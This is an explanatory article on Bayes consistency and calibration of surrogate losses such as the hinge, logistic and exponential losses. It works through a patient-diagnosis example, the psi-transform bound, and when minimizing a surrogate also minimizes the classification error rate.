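# Bayes consistency and whether a surrogate loss shares the intended objective

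## Why are classifiers trained on one loss and judged by another?

Bayes consistency is a property of some loss functions used in machine learning to train classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories such as spam and legitimate mail. A loss function assigns each prediction a number, higher for worse predictions, and training searches for a classifier with a low average loss. People judge the finished classifier by how often it is wrong, so the loss they care about (the target loss) counts mistakes. They usually train it on a different function, the surrogate loss, because that is easier to minimize. Roughly, a surrogate is Bayes-consistent if making it as low as possible also makes the error rate as low as possible.

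As *Beyond Surrogates* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) describes, researchers commonly choose a metric that matches their practical aim, then minimize a differentiable surrogate as a proxy for it. This practice assumes that the metric will improve when the surrogate's average falls, an assumption the paper calls monotonicity.

### Labels, errors and the lowest possible risk

The simplest case has two labels, −1 and +1. Each input x comes with a label y, and the pairs follow a fixed probability distribution that we don't fully know. The same input can have different labels, as when two patients have identical test results but only one is ill. We write η(x) for the probability that the label is +1 when the input is x.

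The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Risk is the expected loss over the distribution, so the risk under the zero-one loss is the probability of a mistake. Some mistakes are unavoidable wherever η(x) is strictly between 0 and 1. The Bayes classifier minimizes this risk by predicting the more likely label at each input x, which is +1 if η(x) is above one half and −1 if it is below. If η(x) is exactly one half, either label is optimal. The Bayes classifier errs at x with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)), and the average of this quantity over all inputs is the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach on the distribution.

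Suppose 60% of patients show symptom pattern A, and 90% of those are ill (label +1). The other 40% show pattern B, and 30% of those are ill. The Bayes classifier labels A as ill and B as healthy, and its risk is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18. A classifier that labels everyone ill has risk 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.34, so its excess risk over the Bayes classifier is 0.34 − 0.18 = 0.16. Bach (2020), in *Learning theory from first principles*, proves a formula that gives the same number more directly. Excess risk comes only from inputs where a classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier, and each such input x has weight |2η(x) − 1|, where η(x) is the probability that the label is +1 given x. Pattern B has weight |2 × 0.3 − 1| = 0.4 and covers 40% of patients, so the excess risk is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Disagreements on inputs where η(x) is close to 1/2 add almost nothing to the excess risk.

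Most learning methods train a scoring function f, which gives each input x a real number, and use the sign of that number as the label. If the true label y is +1 or −1, the product m = y·f(x) is called the margin. It is positive when the sign of the score matches the true label and negative when it does not, and its size is the distance of the score from zero. The zero-one loss is 1 when m is negative and 0 when m is positive. A score of exactly zero needs a convention, and Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) count it as an error in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*. The zero-one loss depends only on the sign of the margin, so f and 100·f have the same error rate, but their surrogate losses will generally differ a great deal.

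### Why nobody minimizes the error rate directly

The usual way to train a model is gradient descent, which computes how the loss would change under a tiny change in each parameter, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. This doesn't work with the zero-one loss. Grosse's course notes, *Lecture 1, Part 3*, use the example of a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and checks the sign of the total. A very small change to a weight leaves every prediction the same unless some example sits exactly on the boundary between the two labels. The number of mistakes doesn't change either, so the derivative is zero and, as Grosse writes, "Gradient descent will go nowhere". At the boundary, the loss jumps and the derivative does not exist. *Differentiable Zero-One Loss via Hypersimplex Projections* (2026) addresses the same problem by constructing a smooth replacement for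 the jump.

Finding the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes can be hard even for search methods that don't use gradients. For linear classifiers, which theorists call halfspaces because a flat boundary cuts the input space in two, it is easy if some halfspace labels every training example correctly. If none does, finding the halfspace with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, which means a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) traces this result back to a paper by Richard Karp.

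In the worst case, it is hard to find a halfspace that even slightly beats guessing, although an excellent one exists. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) considers data that is almost fit by a very simple rule, such as "this feature is present and that one is absent". Every such rule is itself a halfspace. The paper proves that even when one of these rules is right on 99% of the examples, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that is right on 51%, while a constant guess already gets 50%. The same holds for any constants closer to 100% and 50%.

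These statements are about the worst case, and the kind of noise matters a lot. Feldman and colleagues note that halfspaces remain efficiently learnable when the noise flips labels at random. Racca, Sanyal and Singhal (2026), in *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning*, summarize what is known for arbitrary labels. The problem stays hard even if the learner may output any classifier and only has to match the best halfspace. It becomes tractable under strong assumptions about the inputs, such as a Gaussian distribution. Even then, to come within α of the best halfspace's error, known methods need a number of examples that grows like d, the number of features, raised to a power proportional to 1/α², so halving α quadruples the exponent. Time polynomial in d and 1/α is enough if the learner's error may be as large as a constant multiple of the best halfspace's error plus α.

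### The common surrogates

The standard solution is to replace the step with a convex function that still decreases as the margin grows. If the score is linear in the parameters, the average loss is then convex in the parameters too. Any point where the gradient is zero is therefore a global minimum, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a worse local one. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) point out in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* that minimizing a convex surrogate over linear predictors usually takes only polynomial time. They then ask how well the resulting predictor minimizes the error rate.

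Three surrogate losses are very common. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, and AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, uses the exponential loss. Logistic regression uses the logistic loss, which is also the two-label form of cross-entropy, the usual training loss for neural network classifiers.

| Loss | Formula in the margin m | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 2 |
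|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1 if m ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−m)) | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 2.72 | 1 | 0.14 |

At m = 2 the label is right, but the logistic and exponential losses are still above zero, so training can lower them further by raising the scores of examples that are already correct. The hinge loss is zero from m = 1 onward. At m = −5 the zero-one loss is still 1, while the hinge loss is 6, the logistic loss about 5 and the exponential loss about 148. A single example far on the wrong side can therefore outweigh many borderline ones, and a classifier that minimizes the surrogate may misclassify the borderline ones to reduce the loss on that one example.

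Textbooks commonly justify these curves by pointing out that they lie above the step. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) requires a surrogate to be convex and to lie above the zero-one loss everywhere. (The logistic loss with a natural logarithm is only 0.69 at m = 0, so it must be divided by ln 2 to meet the second requirement.) A small average surrogate loss then guarantees a small error rate. Bach objects that this is misleading as the sole justification unless the Bayes risk is zero, and the patient example shows why. The lowest hinge risk that any scoring function can reach there is 0.36, twice the Bayes risk. The bound can therefore guarantee only an error rate of at most 0.36, and the classifier that labels everyone ill already achieves 0.34. With noisy labels, the average surrogate loss cannot get near zero, and knowing that the curve lies above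 the step reveals little about which classifier minimizes it.

Bartlett and colleagues give a further, statistical reason for using surrogates. Some classes of functions can fit any labelling of a sample, however large, so a low error count on the training data is no evidence of a low error rate on new data. For some of these classes, including the ones AdaBoost uses, minimizing the average of a well-behaved surrogate still gives a bound on the error rate for new data.

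### Neural networks

Much of this reasoning comes from work on linear models, and part of it does not apply to deep networks. According to Grosse's notes, training a deep network is a non-convex problem even when the loss is convex, though convex losses still tend to work better.

Smoothness isn't the whole explanation either. In *Planning to Learn*, Osband (2026) considers a classifier that draws its label at random from its own predicted probabilities. If p is the probability it gives to the correct label, its expected accuracy on that example is p, which varies smoothly with the parameters and has an exact gradient, so the classifier can be trained on expected accuracy directly, without a surrogate. When Osband trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet photograph collection, training on expected accuracy reached an expected accuracy of 4.2%, compared with 62% for training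 on cross-entropy.

The two gradients push each example in the same direction and differ only in strength. If p is the probability the network gives the correct class, expected accuracy weights an example by p(1 − p) and cross-entropy weights it by 1 − p. For an example with p = 0.9, the weights are 0.09 and 0.1, which are nearly equal. With p = 0.01, they are about 0.01 and 0.99. Training on accuracy therefore gives almost no weight to the examples the network gets badly wrong, which are nearly all of them at the start of training. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same relation in reinforcement learning, where a model tries an answer and receives a reward if it is right. Such training maximizes the probability of success, while likelihood training maximizes its logarithm, whose gradient is larger by a factor of 1/p.

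The ImageNet gap may not hold in general. Both losses used the same learning rate, which may have suited cross-entropy better. Training on expected accuracy worked on MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, though less well than cross-entropy. When 20% or more of the MNIST training labels were wrong, training on expected accuracy led to fewer mistakes than cross-entropy if each network predicted its most probable label. Osband's comparison also measures networks after a fixed number of updates. Consistency theory concerns the minimum of the surrogate's risk, however long training takes to reach it, so it cannot by itself explain such a difference.

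### Where a trained classifier's errors come from

Suppose a classifier trained on a surrogate loss errs on 25% of new patients when the Bayes risk is 18%. Bartlett and colleagues list three possible sources for the extra seven percentage points. The training sample is finite and may be unrepresentative (estimation error). The class of functions searched during training may contain nothing as good as the Bayes classifier (approximation error). The third possible source is that training minimized a surrogate instead of the zero-one loss.

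Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David turn this into an inequality for the hinge loss. Let H be the hypothesis class, the set of functions over which training searches, and let ε be the amount by which the trained predictor's hinge risk exceeds the lowest hinge risk in H. Then

error rate ≤ (lowest error rate in H) + (lowest hinge risk in H − lowest error rate in H) + ε.

They call the bracketed difference "optimization error". The name is a little misleading, because the term remains even when the computer minimizes the hinge loss perfectly. It is the bound's allowance for the change of loss, and it can be much too large. If H contains every function of the patients' symptoms, the allowance is 0.36 − 0.18 = 0.18. Yet the change of loss adds no classification error in this case, because the scores that minimize the hinge risk are +1 for pattern A and −1 for pattern B, and their signs are exactly the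 Bayes classifier.

Consistency theory began as an attempt to measure how much error the surrogate loss itself adds, apart from other sources of error. Bartlett and colleagues work with expectations over the true distribution, as if the data were unlimited, and let f be any measurable function, which for practical purposes means any function. Any excess error that remains must come from the surrogate. Earlier work that they cite had already shown that particular methods, including the support vector machine, reach the Bayes risk in the limit under suitable conditions. Bartlett and colleagues wanted a general quantitative relation between excess surrogate risk and excess error. In practice, however, no one trains over all measurable functions, and Ben-David and colleagues object that such guarantees are relevant only when the function class contains the Bayes classifier.

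The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) expresses the hope that in optimizing the hinge loss "we end up optimizing the zero-one loss as well". For a consistent surrogate, a theorem proves this under stated conditions. *Statistical Learning Theory for Distributional Classification* (2026) asks "in which sense does a surrogate loss maintain the original task?" and answers with the mathematical condition behind such theorems. A further question is partly about words and partly about what training does. The computer evaluates only the surrogate, while the people who run it want few mistakes. Does the theorem make a low error rate the objective of training, or is the surrogate still the objective, with a low error rate following from its minimization when the conditions hold?

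## What does Bayes consistency guarantee?

Let φ be a surrogate loss that depends only on the margin, so that a score f(x) on an example with label y has loss φ(y·f(x)). The surrogate excess of f is its surrogate risk minus the lowest surrogate risk that any measurable function can reach. The target excess is its error rate minus the Bayes risk. The loss φ is Bayes-consistent if, for every distribution over inputs and labels and every sequence of measurable functions f₁, f₂, …, the target excess tends to zero whenever the surrogate excess does.

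The definition covers every distribution because nobody knows η(x), the probability of the label +1 at input x, when choosing a loss. A loss that behaves well on clean data but fails on noisy data is not Bayes consistent. The definition also covers every sequence of functions, so consistency is a property of the loss alone, whatever method produced the functions. It uses a limit partly because an exact minimizer may not exist. If an input always has the label +1, the logistic loss there keeps falling towards zero as the score grows, but no finite score makes it zero.

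Fisher consistency, a slightly older notion, concerns only exact minimizers. Lin, in *A Note on Margin-based Loss Functions in Classification* (2001 technical report, published in a journal in 2004), calls a loss Fisher consistent for classification if the function that minimizes its risk on the true distribution has the same sign as η(x) − 1/2. The term comes from statistical estimation, where a Fisher-consistent procedure gives the right answer when applied to the whole population. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) still treats Fisher consistency as the basic guarantee for a surrogate. The definition does not cover functions that come close to the minimum without reaching it, such as trained classifiers.

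### One input at a time

A measurable function may take any value at one input, whatever its values elsewhere. Minimizing the surrogate risk over all measurable functions therefore splits into a separate problem at each input. Fix one input, write η for its probability of the label +1, and let a be the score there. The expected surrogate loss at that input is

C(a) = η·φ(a) + (1 − η)·φ(−a).

Bartlett and colleagues compare two minimum values of this conditional risk. H(η) is the lowest value of C(a) over all scores a. H⁻(η) is the lowest value over scores that are zero or have the wrong sign, meaning a ≤ 0 when η is above one half and a ≥ 0 when η is below it. (Strictly, both are infima, because there may be no score that attains them.) The lowest possible surrogate risk is the average of H(η(x)) over all inputs.

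The loss φ is calibrated if H⁻(η) > H(η) for every η ≠ 1/2. This means that restricting the prediction at an input to the wrong sign strictly raises the lowest expected surrogate loss achievable there. At η = 1/2 both labels are equally good, so the condition does not apply.

For the hinge loss the calculation is short. Between a = −1 and a = 1 both hinge terms are active, and

C(a) = η(1 − a) + (1 − η)(1 + a) = 1 − (2η − 1)a.

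This is a straight line in a, sloping down if η is above 1/2 and up if η is below it, and the conditional risk falls no further outside the interval from −1 to 1. The minimizing score is therefore +1 when η > 1/2 and −1 when η < 1/2, which is the sign of η − 1/2. The minimum conditional risk is H(η) = 1 − |2η − 1| = 2·min(η, 1 − η). That is twice the Bayes classifier's error at the input, which is why the lowest hinge risk in the patient example was 0.36 and the Bayes risk was 0.18. With the wrong sign, the best available score is 0, so H⁻(η) = 1. The difference H⁻(η) − H(η) is |2η − 1|, which is positive whenever η ≠ 1/2, so the hinge loss is calibrated.

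The logistic loss needs a derivative. Its conditional risk is η·ln(1 + e^(−a)) + (1 − η)·ln(1 + e^a), and differentiating with respect to a gives

C′(a) = [(1 − η)e^a − η] / (1 + e^a).

This is zero when e^a = η/(1 − η), so the minimizing score is ln(η/(1 − η)), the log-odds of the label +1. The log-odds are positive exactly when η is above one half. The table adds two more losses and gives the minimizing scores for the two symptom patterns in the patient example.

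| Loss | Minimizing score | Pattern A (η = 0.9) | Pattern B (η = 0.3) | H(η) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | sign of η − 1/2 | 1 | −1 | 2·min(η, 1 − η) |
| Logistic | ln(η/(1 − η)) | 2.20 | −0.85 | −η ln η − (1 − η) ln(1 − η) |
| Exponential | ½ ln(η/(1 − η)) | 1.10 | −0.42 | 2√(η(1 − η)) |
| Squared, (1 − m)² | 2η − 1 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 4η(1 − η) |

All four losses lead to the Bayes classifier, but their minimizers don't all carry the same information about η(x). In *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, Zhang (2004) interprets minimizing a convex surrogate as a way of estimating η(x), with each loss measuring distance from the true η(x) differently. If the minimizer is a, then η is 1/(1 + e^(−a)) for the logistic loss and (1 + a)/2 for the squared loss. The hinge minimizer is +1 at both η = 0.51 and η = 0.99, so it shows only which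 label is more likely. A loss that is calibrated in the sense of this theory therefore need not produce calibrated probability forecasts.

### From one input to the error rate

Calibration concerns single inputs, so it does not obviously control the error rate over a whole distribution. A function might be slightly wrong at many inputs, each with a different η. Bartlett and colleagues address this with the ψ-transform, a function that depends only on the loss.

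Take an input where |2η − 1| = θ. The wrong label there adds θ to the target excess, by the formula used for the patients, and at least H⁻(η) − H(η) to the surrogate excess. As a function of θ, this smallest surrogate cost of a wrong label is

ψ̃(θ) = H⁻((1 + θ)/2) − H((1 + θ)/2).

Inputs with η = (1 − θ)/2 give the same value by symmetry. The ψ-transform ψ is the largest convex function that nowhere exceeds ψ̃. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ for θ between 0 and 1, and for the exponential loss, ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²).

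The step from ψ̃ to ψ is necessary because a distribution can mix inputs with different values of θ. Bartlett and colleagues give an artificial loss for which this matters. It equals 4 for margins of zero or less, except 3 at −1, and 0 for positive margins, except 2 at 1. Here ψ̃(1/2) = 1.75, so a wrong label at a single input with θ = 1/2 gives a surrogate excess of at least 1.75. Now suppose that half of the inputs have θ = 1 and the other half have θ = 0. Mislabelling the first half gives the same target excess of 1/2, but the surrogate excess can be as low as 1.5, which is half of ψ̃(1) = 3. The convex function ψ accounts for such mixtures and equals 1.5 at 1/2. When φ is convex and calibrated, ψ̃ is already convex and the two functions are equal.

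The theorem is that, for every nonnegative loss φ, every measurable f and every distribution,

ψ(target excess of f) ≤ surrogate excess of f.

The proof tracks how much each wrong label adds to the surrogate loss. An input x is bad if the sign of f(x) differs from the Bayes classifier's label.

1. The target excess is the average, over all inputs, of a quantity that equals |2η(x) − 1| at bad inputs and 0 at the others.
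2. Since ψ is convex, ψ of an average is at most the average of ψ (Jensen's inequality). Since ψ(0) = 0, the inputs that are not bad still contribute nothing. So ψ(target excess) is at most the average of a quantity that equals ψ(|2η(x) − 1|) at bad inputs and 0 elsewhere.
3. Since ψ never exceeds ψ̃, replacing ψ by ψ̃ can only raise this average. At a bad input the quantity is now H⁻(η(x)) − H(η(x)).
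4. At a bad input the score f(x) has the wrong sign, so its conditional surrogate risk is at least H⁻(η(x)). The quantity from step 3 is therefore no larger than the surrogate excess at that input.
5. At every other input the quantity is 0, and the surrogate excess there is at least 0 because H is a minimum. Averaging over all inputs gives the surrogate excess of f on the right-hand side.

The patient example shows where the inequality is loose. A classifier that gives pattern A the score 1 and pattern B the score 0.01 labels everyone ill, so its target excess is 0.16, as before. Under the hinge loss, pattern A has no surrogate excess. Pattern B has conditional risk 1.004, compared with a minimum of 0.6, and covers 40% of patients, so the surrogate excess is 0.4 × 0.404 = 0.1616, almost exactly the bound. Raising pattern B's score to 1 leaves the labels and the target excess unchanged but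 raises the surrogate excess to 0.32. The slack comes from step 4, because a confidently wrong score has a higher hinge loss than a barely wrong one.

No better bound of this form exists. For any θ between 0 and 1, Bartlett and colleagues construct a distribution on two inputs and a function whose target excess is exactly θ and whose surrogate excess is arbitrarily close to ψ(θ). A bound that replaced ψ with a larger function would therefore fail on one of these distributions.

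### Why calibration and consistency coincide

The inequality holds even for useless losses, but for them it may reduce to the fact that the surrogate excess is at least zero. Calibration makes it informative. If φ is calibrated, ψ(θ) is positive for every θ > 0, and since ψ is convex with ψ(0) = 0, it is strictly increasing. Suppose the target excess of a sequence of functions exceeds some c > 0 infinitely often. Each time, the surrogate excess is at least ψ(c), a fixed positive number, so it cannot tend to zero. Therefore, if the surrogate excess tends to zero, the target excess does too, which means φ is Bayes-consistent.

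Conversely, if φ is not calibrated, then at some η other than one half, scores of the wrong sign can bring the conditional risk arbitrarily close to H(η). On a distribution with a single input that has this η, a sequence of such scores can drive the surrogate excess to zero. The classifier still predicts the less likely label at every step, so its target excess stays at |2η − 1|. This violates the definition, which must hold for every distribution.

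Checking single inputs is therefore enough to determine whether the loss is consistent for all distributions. The theorem is also stronger than the definition requires, because the same ψ relates the two excesses on every distribution, while the definition would allow a different relation on each. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) distinguishes Fisher consistency, the minimum property, from a uniform inequality, which is stronger and quantitative. The two coincide for convex margin losses with two labels, but the uniform inequality need not hold for prediction problems in general.

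### Which losses pass the test

Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex loss φ is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at 0 and φ′(0) < 0.

One direction of the proof needs only the slope of the conditional risk C at a = 0, which is (2η − 1)·φ′(0). If φ′(0) is negative and η is above one half, this slope is negative, so a small positive score does better than zero. Because C is convex, it lies above its tangent line at zero, so every negative score does at least as badly as zero. The best wrong-signed score is therefore 0, with H⁻(η) = φ(0), and some positive score beats it. The argument for η below one half is symmetric. If φ′(0) is zero or positive, the same tangent line shows that no score with the right sign beats zero, and calibration fails. The hinge, logistic, exponential and squared losses all have a negative slope at zero. The hinge loss has a kink at a margin of 1,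 but this does not affect calibration.

A kink at zero is different, and Bartlett and colleagues give an example that looks harmless:

φ(m) = e^(−2m) if m ≤ 0, and φ(m) = e^(−m) if m > 0.

This loss is strictly convex and always decreasing, with a slope of −2 just to the left of zero and −1 just to the right. Raising the score at some input from 0 to a small positive t gives examples labeled +1 a positive margin, which lowers their loss by about t, and gives examples labeled −1 a negative margin, which raises their loss by about 2t. Moving the score toward either label therefore lowers the expected loss only if that label is more than twice as likely as the other. The minimizing score is exactly zero whenever η, the probability of the label +1, is from 1/3 to 2/3.

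At η = 0.4, for instance, the conditional risk is 1 at a score of 0, about 1.03 at −0.1 and about 1.09 at +0.1. The minimizer is therefore zero, which doesn't determine a label, although −1 is clearly the better one. Bartlett and colleagues assign the label −1 to a zero score in their theorem, which is right here but wrong at η = 0.6, where the minimizer is also zero. Scores near zero can also give the wrong label. At η = 0.4, a score of 0.01 has a surrogate excess of only about 0.008, and a score of 0.001 has about a tenth of that. Yet both predict +1, which is wrong 60% of the time, when predicting −1 would be wrong only 40% of the time. This loss does give the right sign on inputs where one label is more than twice as likely as the other, but it fails on noisier inputs.

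The example also shows that lying above the zero-one loss, the textbook explanation for why a surrogate works, is not sufficient for consistency. The kinked loss lies above the zero-one loss everywhere and is still inconsistent. The condition is necessary up to scale, however, because Bartlett and colleagues show that every calibrated loss lies above the zero-one loss once multiplied by a suitable positive constant. Otherwise, the loss could get arbitrarily close to zero at margins of zero or less, and at an input that always has the label +1, a wrong-signed score would do as well as any other.

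Convexity is neither sufficient nor necessary for Bayes consistency. Lin assumes only that φ(z) < φ(−z) for every positive z and that φ has a nonzero derivative at 0. When η is above one half, replacing a negative score a with −a changes the conditional risk by −(2η − 1)(φ(a) − φ(−a)). This change is negative under the first assumption, so no negative score can be a minimizer. The second assumption rules out a minimizer at zero. The kinked loss satisfies the first assumption but violates the second.

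The sigmoid loss 1 − tanh(m), a smooth S-shaped version of the step, is calibrated but not convex. Bartlett and colleagues find that it has the same ψ as the hinge loss. Every score minimizes its conditional risk at η = 1/2, but no score does at any other η, because the risk only approaches its lowest value as the score goes to plus or minus infinity. Their definition of calibration still applies because it compares H and H⁻, which doesn't require a minimizer. But calibration doesn't measure how hard a loss is to minimize, and the sigmoid loss lacks the convexity that made surrogates attractive.

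Whether a loss is consistent also depends on the target. Steinwart (2005), in *Consistency of Support Vector Machines and Other Regularized Kernel Classifiers*, considers a hinge loss that weights the two labels differently, which practitioners sometimes recommend when one label is rare. Suppose the loss on ill patients counts three times as much as the loss on healthy ones. The minimizing score then turns positive at η = 1/4 instead of 1/2, so pattern B, with η = 0.3, gets the label "ill". This loss is inconsistent for the error rate, because it leads to the classifier that labels everyone ill, which has an error rate of 34%. But if a missed illness is three times as bad as a false alarm, 1/4 is the right threshold. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* defines Fisher consistency for such targets by replacing one half with a threshold that depends on how much each kind of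 error counts. It also cites a 2012 result by Scott that, for convex losses differentiable at 0, again reduces the condition to one on their derivatives at that point.

### Earlier proofs

Several people developed parts of this theory at about the same time, mostly to explain why boosting and support vector machines classify so well when they minimize something other than the number of mistakes. Zhang credits Leo Breiman as the first to study the question for boosting, using the exponential loss and assuming unlimited data.

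Zhang then proved an inequality between the two excesses for a general class of convex losses. Suppose that the minimizing score is positive whenever η > 1/2, and that there are constants c > 0 and s ≥ 1 such that |η − 1/2|^s is at most c^s times the surrogate excess of the score 0. Then the target excess is at most 2c times the (1/s)-th power of the surrogate excess. The hinge loss satisfies this with s = 1 and c = 1/2, which gives the same bound as the ψ-transform. Bartlett and colleagues present their theorem as a simplification and extension of Zhang's. They drop the convexity and growth conditions and show that their bound is the best possible.

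Lugosi and Vayatis (2004), in *On the Bayes-Risk Consistency of Regularized Boosting Methods*, proved the limit statement for losses that are differentiable, strictly convex and strictly monotone, which include the exponential and logistic losses but not the hinge. They first set aside the inputs where η(x) is within δ of one half, since mistakes there add at most 2δ to the target excess. On all other inputs, a wrong label incurs at least some fixed amount of surrogate excess, so if the surrogate excess tends to zero, the share of inputs with such mistakes must too. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the target excess also tends to zero. The argument is easy to follow but does not yield an explicit inequality like the ψ-transform's.

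Steinwart removed the need for convexity and covered the hinge loss. For a continuous loss, consistency on all distributions clearly requires the scores that minimize the expected surrogate loss to have the same sign as the Bayes classifier. Steinwart proved that this condition is also sufficient, and called the result surprising. The guarantee is a limit statement. A small enough surrogate excess keeps the target excess within any chosen tolerance, but how small it must be may depend on the distribution.

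### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee applies only once the excess surrogate risk is small. It does not provide a way to make that risk small, and the theorem applies to a trained classifier only under three assumptions.

First, risks are averages over the true distribution, while training lowers the average loss on a sample. The two can diverge even for a calibrated loss. Lugosi and Vayatis point out that if AdaBoost runs long enough with no limit on the total weight of the classifiers it combines, it will overfit and fail to reach the Bayes risk on most distributions. They cap the total weight and raise the cap slowly as the number n of examples grows. For the exponential loss, a cap of (ln n)/4 grows slowly enough. If combinations of the simple classifiers can also approximate the surrogate's minimizer, the error rate converges to the Bayes risk. Steinwart proves a similar result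 for support vector machines whose regularization weakens slowly enough as data accumulate.

These results don't guarantee a rate of convergence. As Steinwart notes, no classifier can approach the Bayes risk at one rate that holds for all distributions. The function ψ is the same for every distribution, but the amount of data needed to make the surrogate excess small depends on the unknown distribution.

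Training must also get close to the lowest surrogate risk. If some surrogate excess remains when training stops, a calibrated loss still guarantees that the target excess is at most the value that ψ maps to the remaining surrogate excess, but this bound may be too loose to be useful.

The last assumption is the least realistic. The lowest surrogate risk in the theorem is the lowest over all measurable functions, and *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (2025) describes Bayes consistency as "inherently asymptotic" and applicable only to this family. If training searches only a class H of functions, the surrogate excess of the result is the gap between its surrogate risk and the lowest in H, plus the gap between the lowest in H and the lowest over all measurable functions. More data and longer training can shrink the first gap, but the choice of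 H fixes the second. When the second gap is positive, as it usually is for linear functions, the surrogate excess cannot tend to zero, so Bayes consistency guarantees nothing about the error rate.

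## How close to its minimum must the surrogate be before the error is low?

If training with a calibrated loss stops at a surrogate excess of s, the ψ inequality implies that the target excess is at most ψ⁻¹(s). This bound varies greatly between surrogates.

### The ψ-transform of four losses

For a convex calibrated loss φ, Bartlett and colleagues give the formula

ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2).

It follows from the definition of ψ, because H⁻ equals φ(0) for such losses.

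For the logistic loss, φ(0) = ln 2, and H(η) = −η ln η − (1 − η) ln(1 − η). This is the binary entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the label is, which peaks at ln 2 when η = 1/2. Substituting η = (1 + θ)/2 gives

H((1 + θ)/2) = ln 2 − ½[(1 + θ) ln(1 + θ) + (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ)].

The two ln 2 terms cancel, which leaves

ψ(θ) = ½[(1 + θ) ln(1 + θ) + (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ)].

This function has no simple inverse, but the textbook chapter *Surrogate Loss Functions* bounds the function between θ²/2 and θ² ln 2. For small θ, it is very close to θ²/2.

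The table gives the inverse of ψ at two values of the surrogate excess. The truncated quadratic loss equals the squared loss up to a margin of 1 and is zero beyond it.

| Loss | ψ(θ) | Target excess at most, if surrogate excess is 0.02 | The same, if it is 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Truncated quadratic, max(0, 1 − m)² | θ² | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.20 | 0.020 |
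| Logistic | ½[(1 + θ) ln(1 + θ) + (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ)] | 0.20 | 0.020 |

In the patient example, the Bayes risk was 18%, so a hinge excess of 0.02 guarantees an error rate of at most 20%. A logistic excess of 0.02 guarantees only that the error rate is at most about 38%, which is worse than the 34% from labelling everyone ill. Reducing the surrogate excess by a factor of 100 reduces the hinge bound on excess error by the same factor, but reduces the other three bounds by a factor of only about 10.

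The logistic bound is large because a classifier can have a small logistic excess and still have a much larger target excess. Suppose every input has η = 0.6 and the classifier gives every input a score just below zero. It predicts −1 and is wrong 60% of the time instead of 40%, so the target excess is 0.2. Its logistic risk is about 0.693 and the minimum is 0.673, so the surrogate excess is only 0.02. This excess is small because the classifier gives the label +1 a probability of almost 50%, which is close to the true 60% but on the wrong side of one half. Under the hinge loss, the same scores have a risk of about 1 and the minimum is 0.8, so the surrogate excess is about 0.2, as large as the target excess.

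The numbers in the table depend on the scale of each loss. If we multiply the logistic loss by ten, ψ also grows tenfold, and a surrogate excess of 0.02 now guarantees a target excess of at most 0.063. This is not an improvement, because every classifier's surrogate excess has grown tenfold too. Changing the logarithm from base e to base 2 also rescales the loss, lowering the logistic entry for 0.02 from 0.20 to 0.17. Comparing two losses at a single value of the surrogate excess therefore makes little sense. The rate at which each bound shrinks does not depend on scale. Halving the logistic bound requires cutting the surrogate excess to about a quarter of its value, while halving the hinge bound requires cutting it to half.

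### One bound for all distributions, or one for each

In 2007 Steinwart developed a theory that distinguishes a single bound for all distributions, like those in the table, from a separate guarantee for each distribution. The theory applies to any pair of target and surrogate losses, and its main tool is the calibration function.

For a fixed input with fixed label probabilities and a given ε > 0, the calibration function δ(ε) is the smallest surrogate excess among scores whose conditional target risk is at least ε above the lowest possible. For the zero-one loss with two labels, predicting the less likely label adds |2η − 1| to the conditional risk. So δ(ε) equals H⁻(η) − H(η) for ε up to |2η − 1| (apart from conventions about a score of exactly zero). For larger ε, it is infinite because no score has that much excess target risk.

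A surrogate is calibrated for the target if δ(ε) > 0 for every ε > 0, every input and every set of label probabilities. *Surrogate Loss Functions* shows that, for a bounded target loss, calibration is equivalent to the guarantee holding for each distribution separately.

Uniform calibration is stronger because it requires that, for each ε, δ(ε) stay above a single positive number across all inputs and label probabilities. If it does, and the target loss is bounded, the same inequality, with the same function, relates the two excesses on every distribution. The chapter also proves that no such inequality exists without uniform calibration.

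Suppose patients come from infinitely many clinics, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and training multiplies the hinge loss by 1/k for patients of clinic k. The weight is positive everywhere, so the loss is calibrated. But if all patients come from clinic k and all are ill, a classifier that calls them healthy has a target excess of 1 and a surrogate excess that may be as low as 1/k. Since k can be arbitrarily large, every positive bound on the surrogate excess allows total failure on some distribution.

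The guarantee still holds on any single distribution. The share of patients in clinics numbered above K shrinks to zero as K grows, and in the remaining clinics the target excess is at most K times the surrogate excess. If the average clinic number of a patient is finite, choosing K to balance these two terms bounds the target excess by a constant times the square root of the surrogate excess. The constant depends on that average, so we would have to know the average to use the bound. *Surrogate Loss Functions* proves a general version, in which the rate improves as inputs with weak calibration become rarer.

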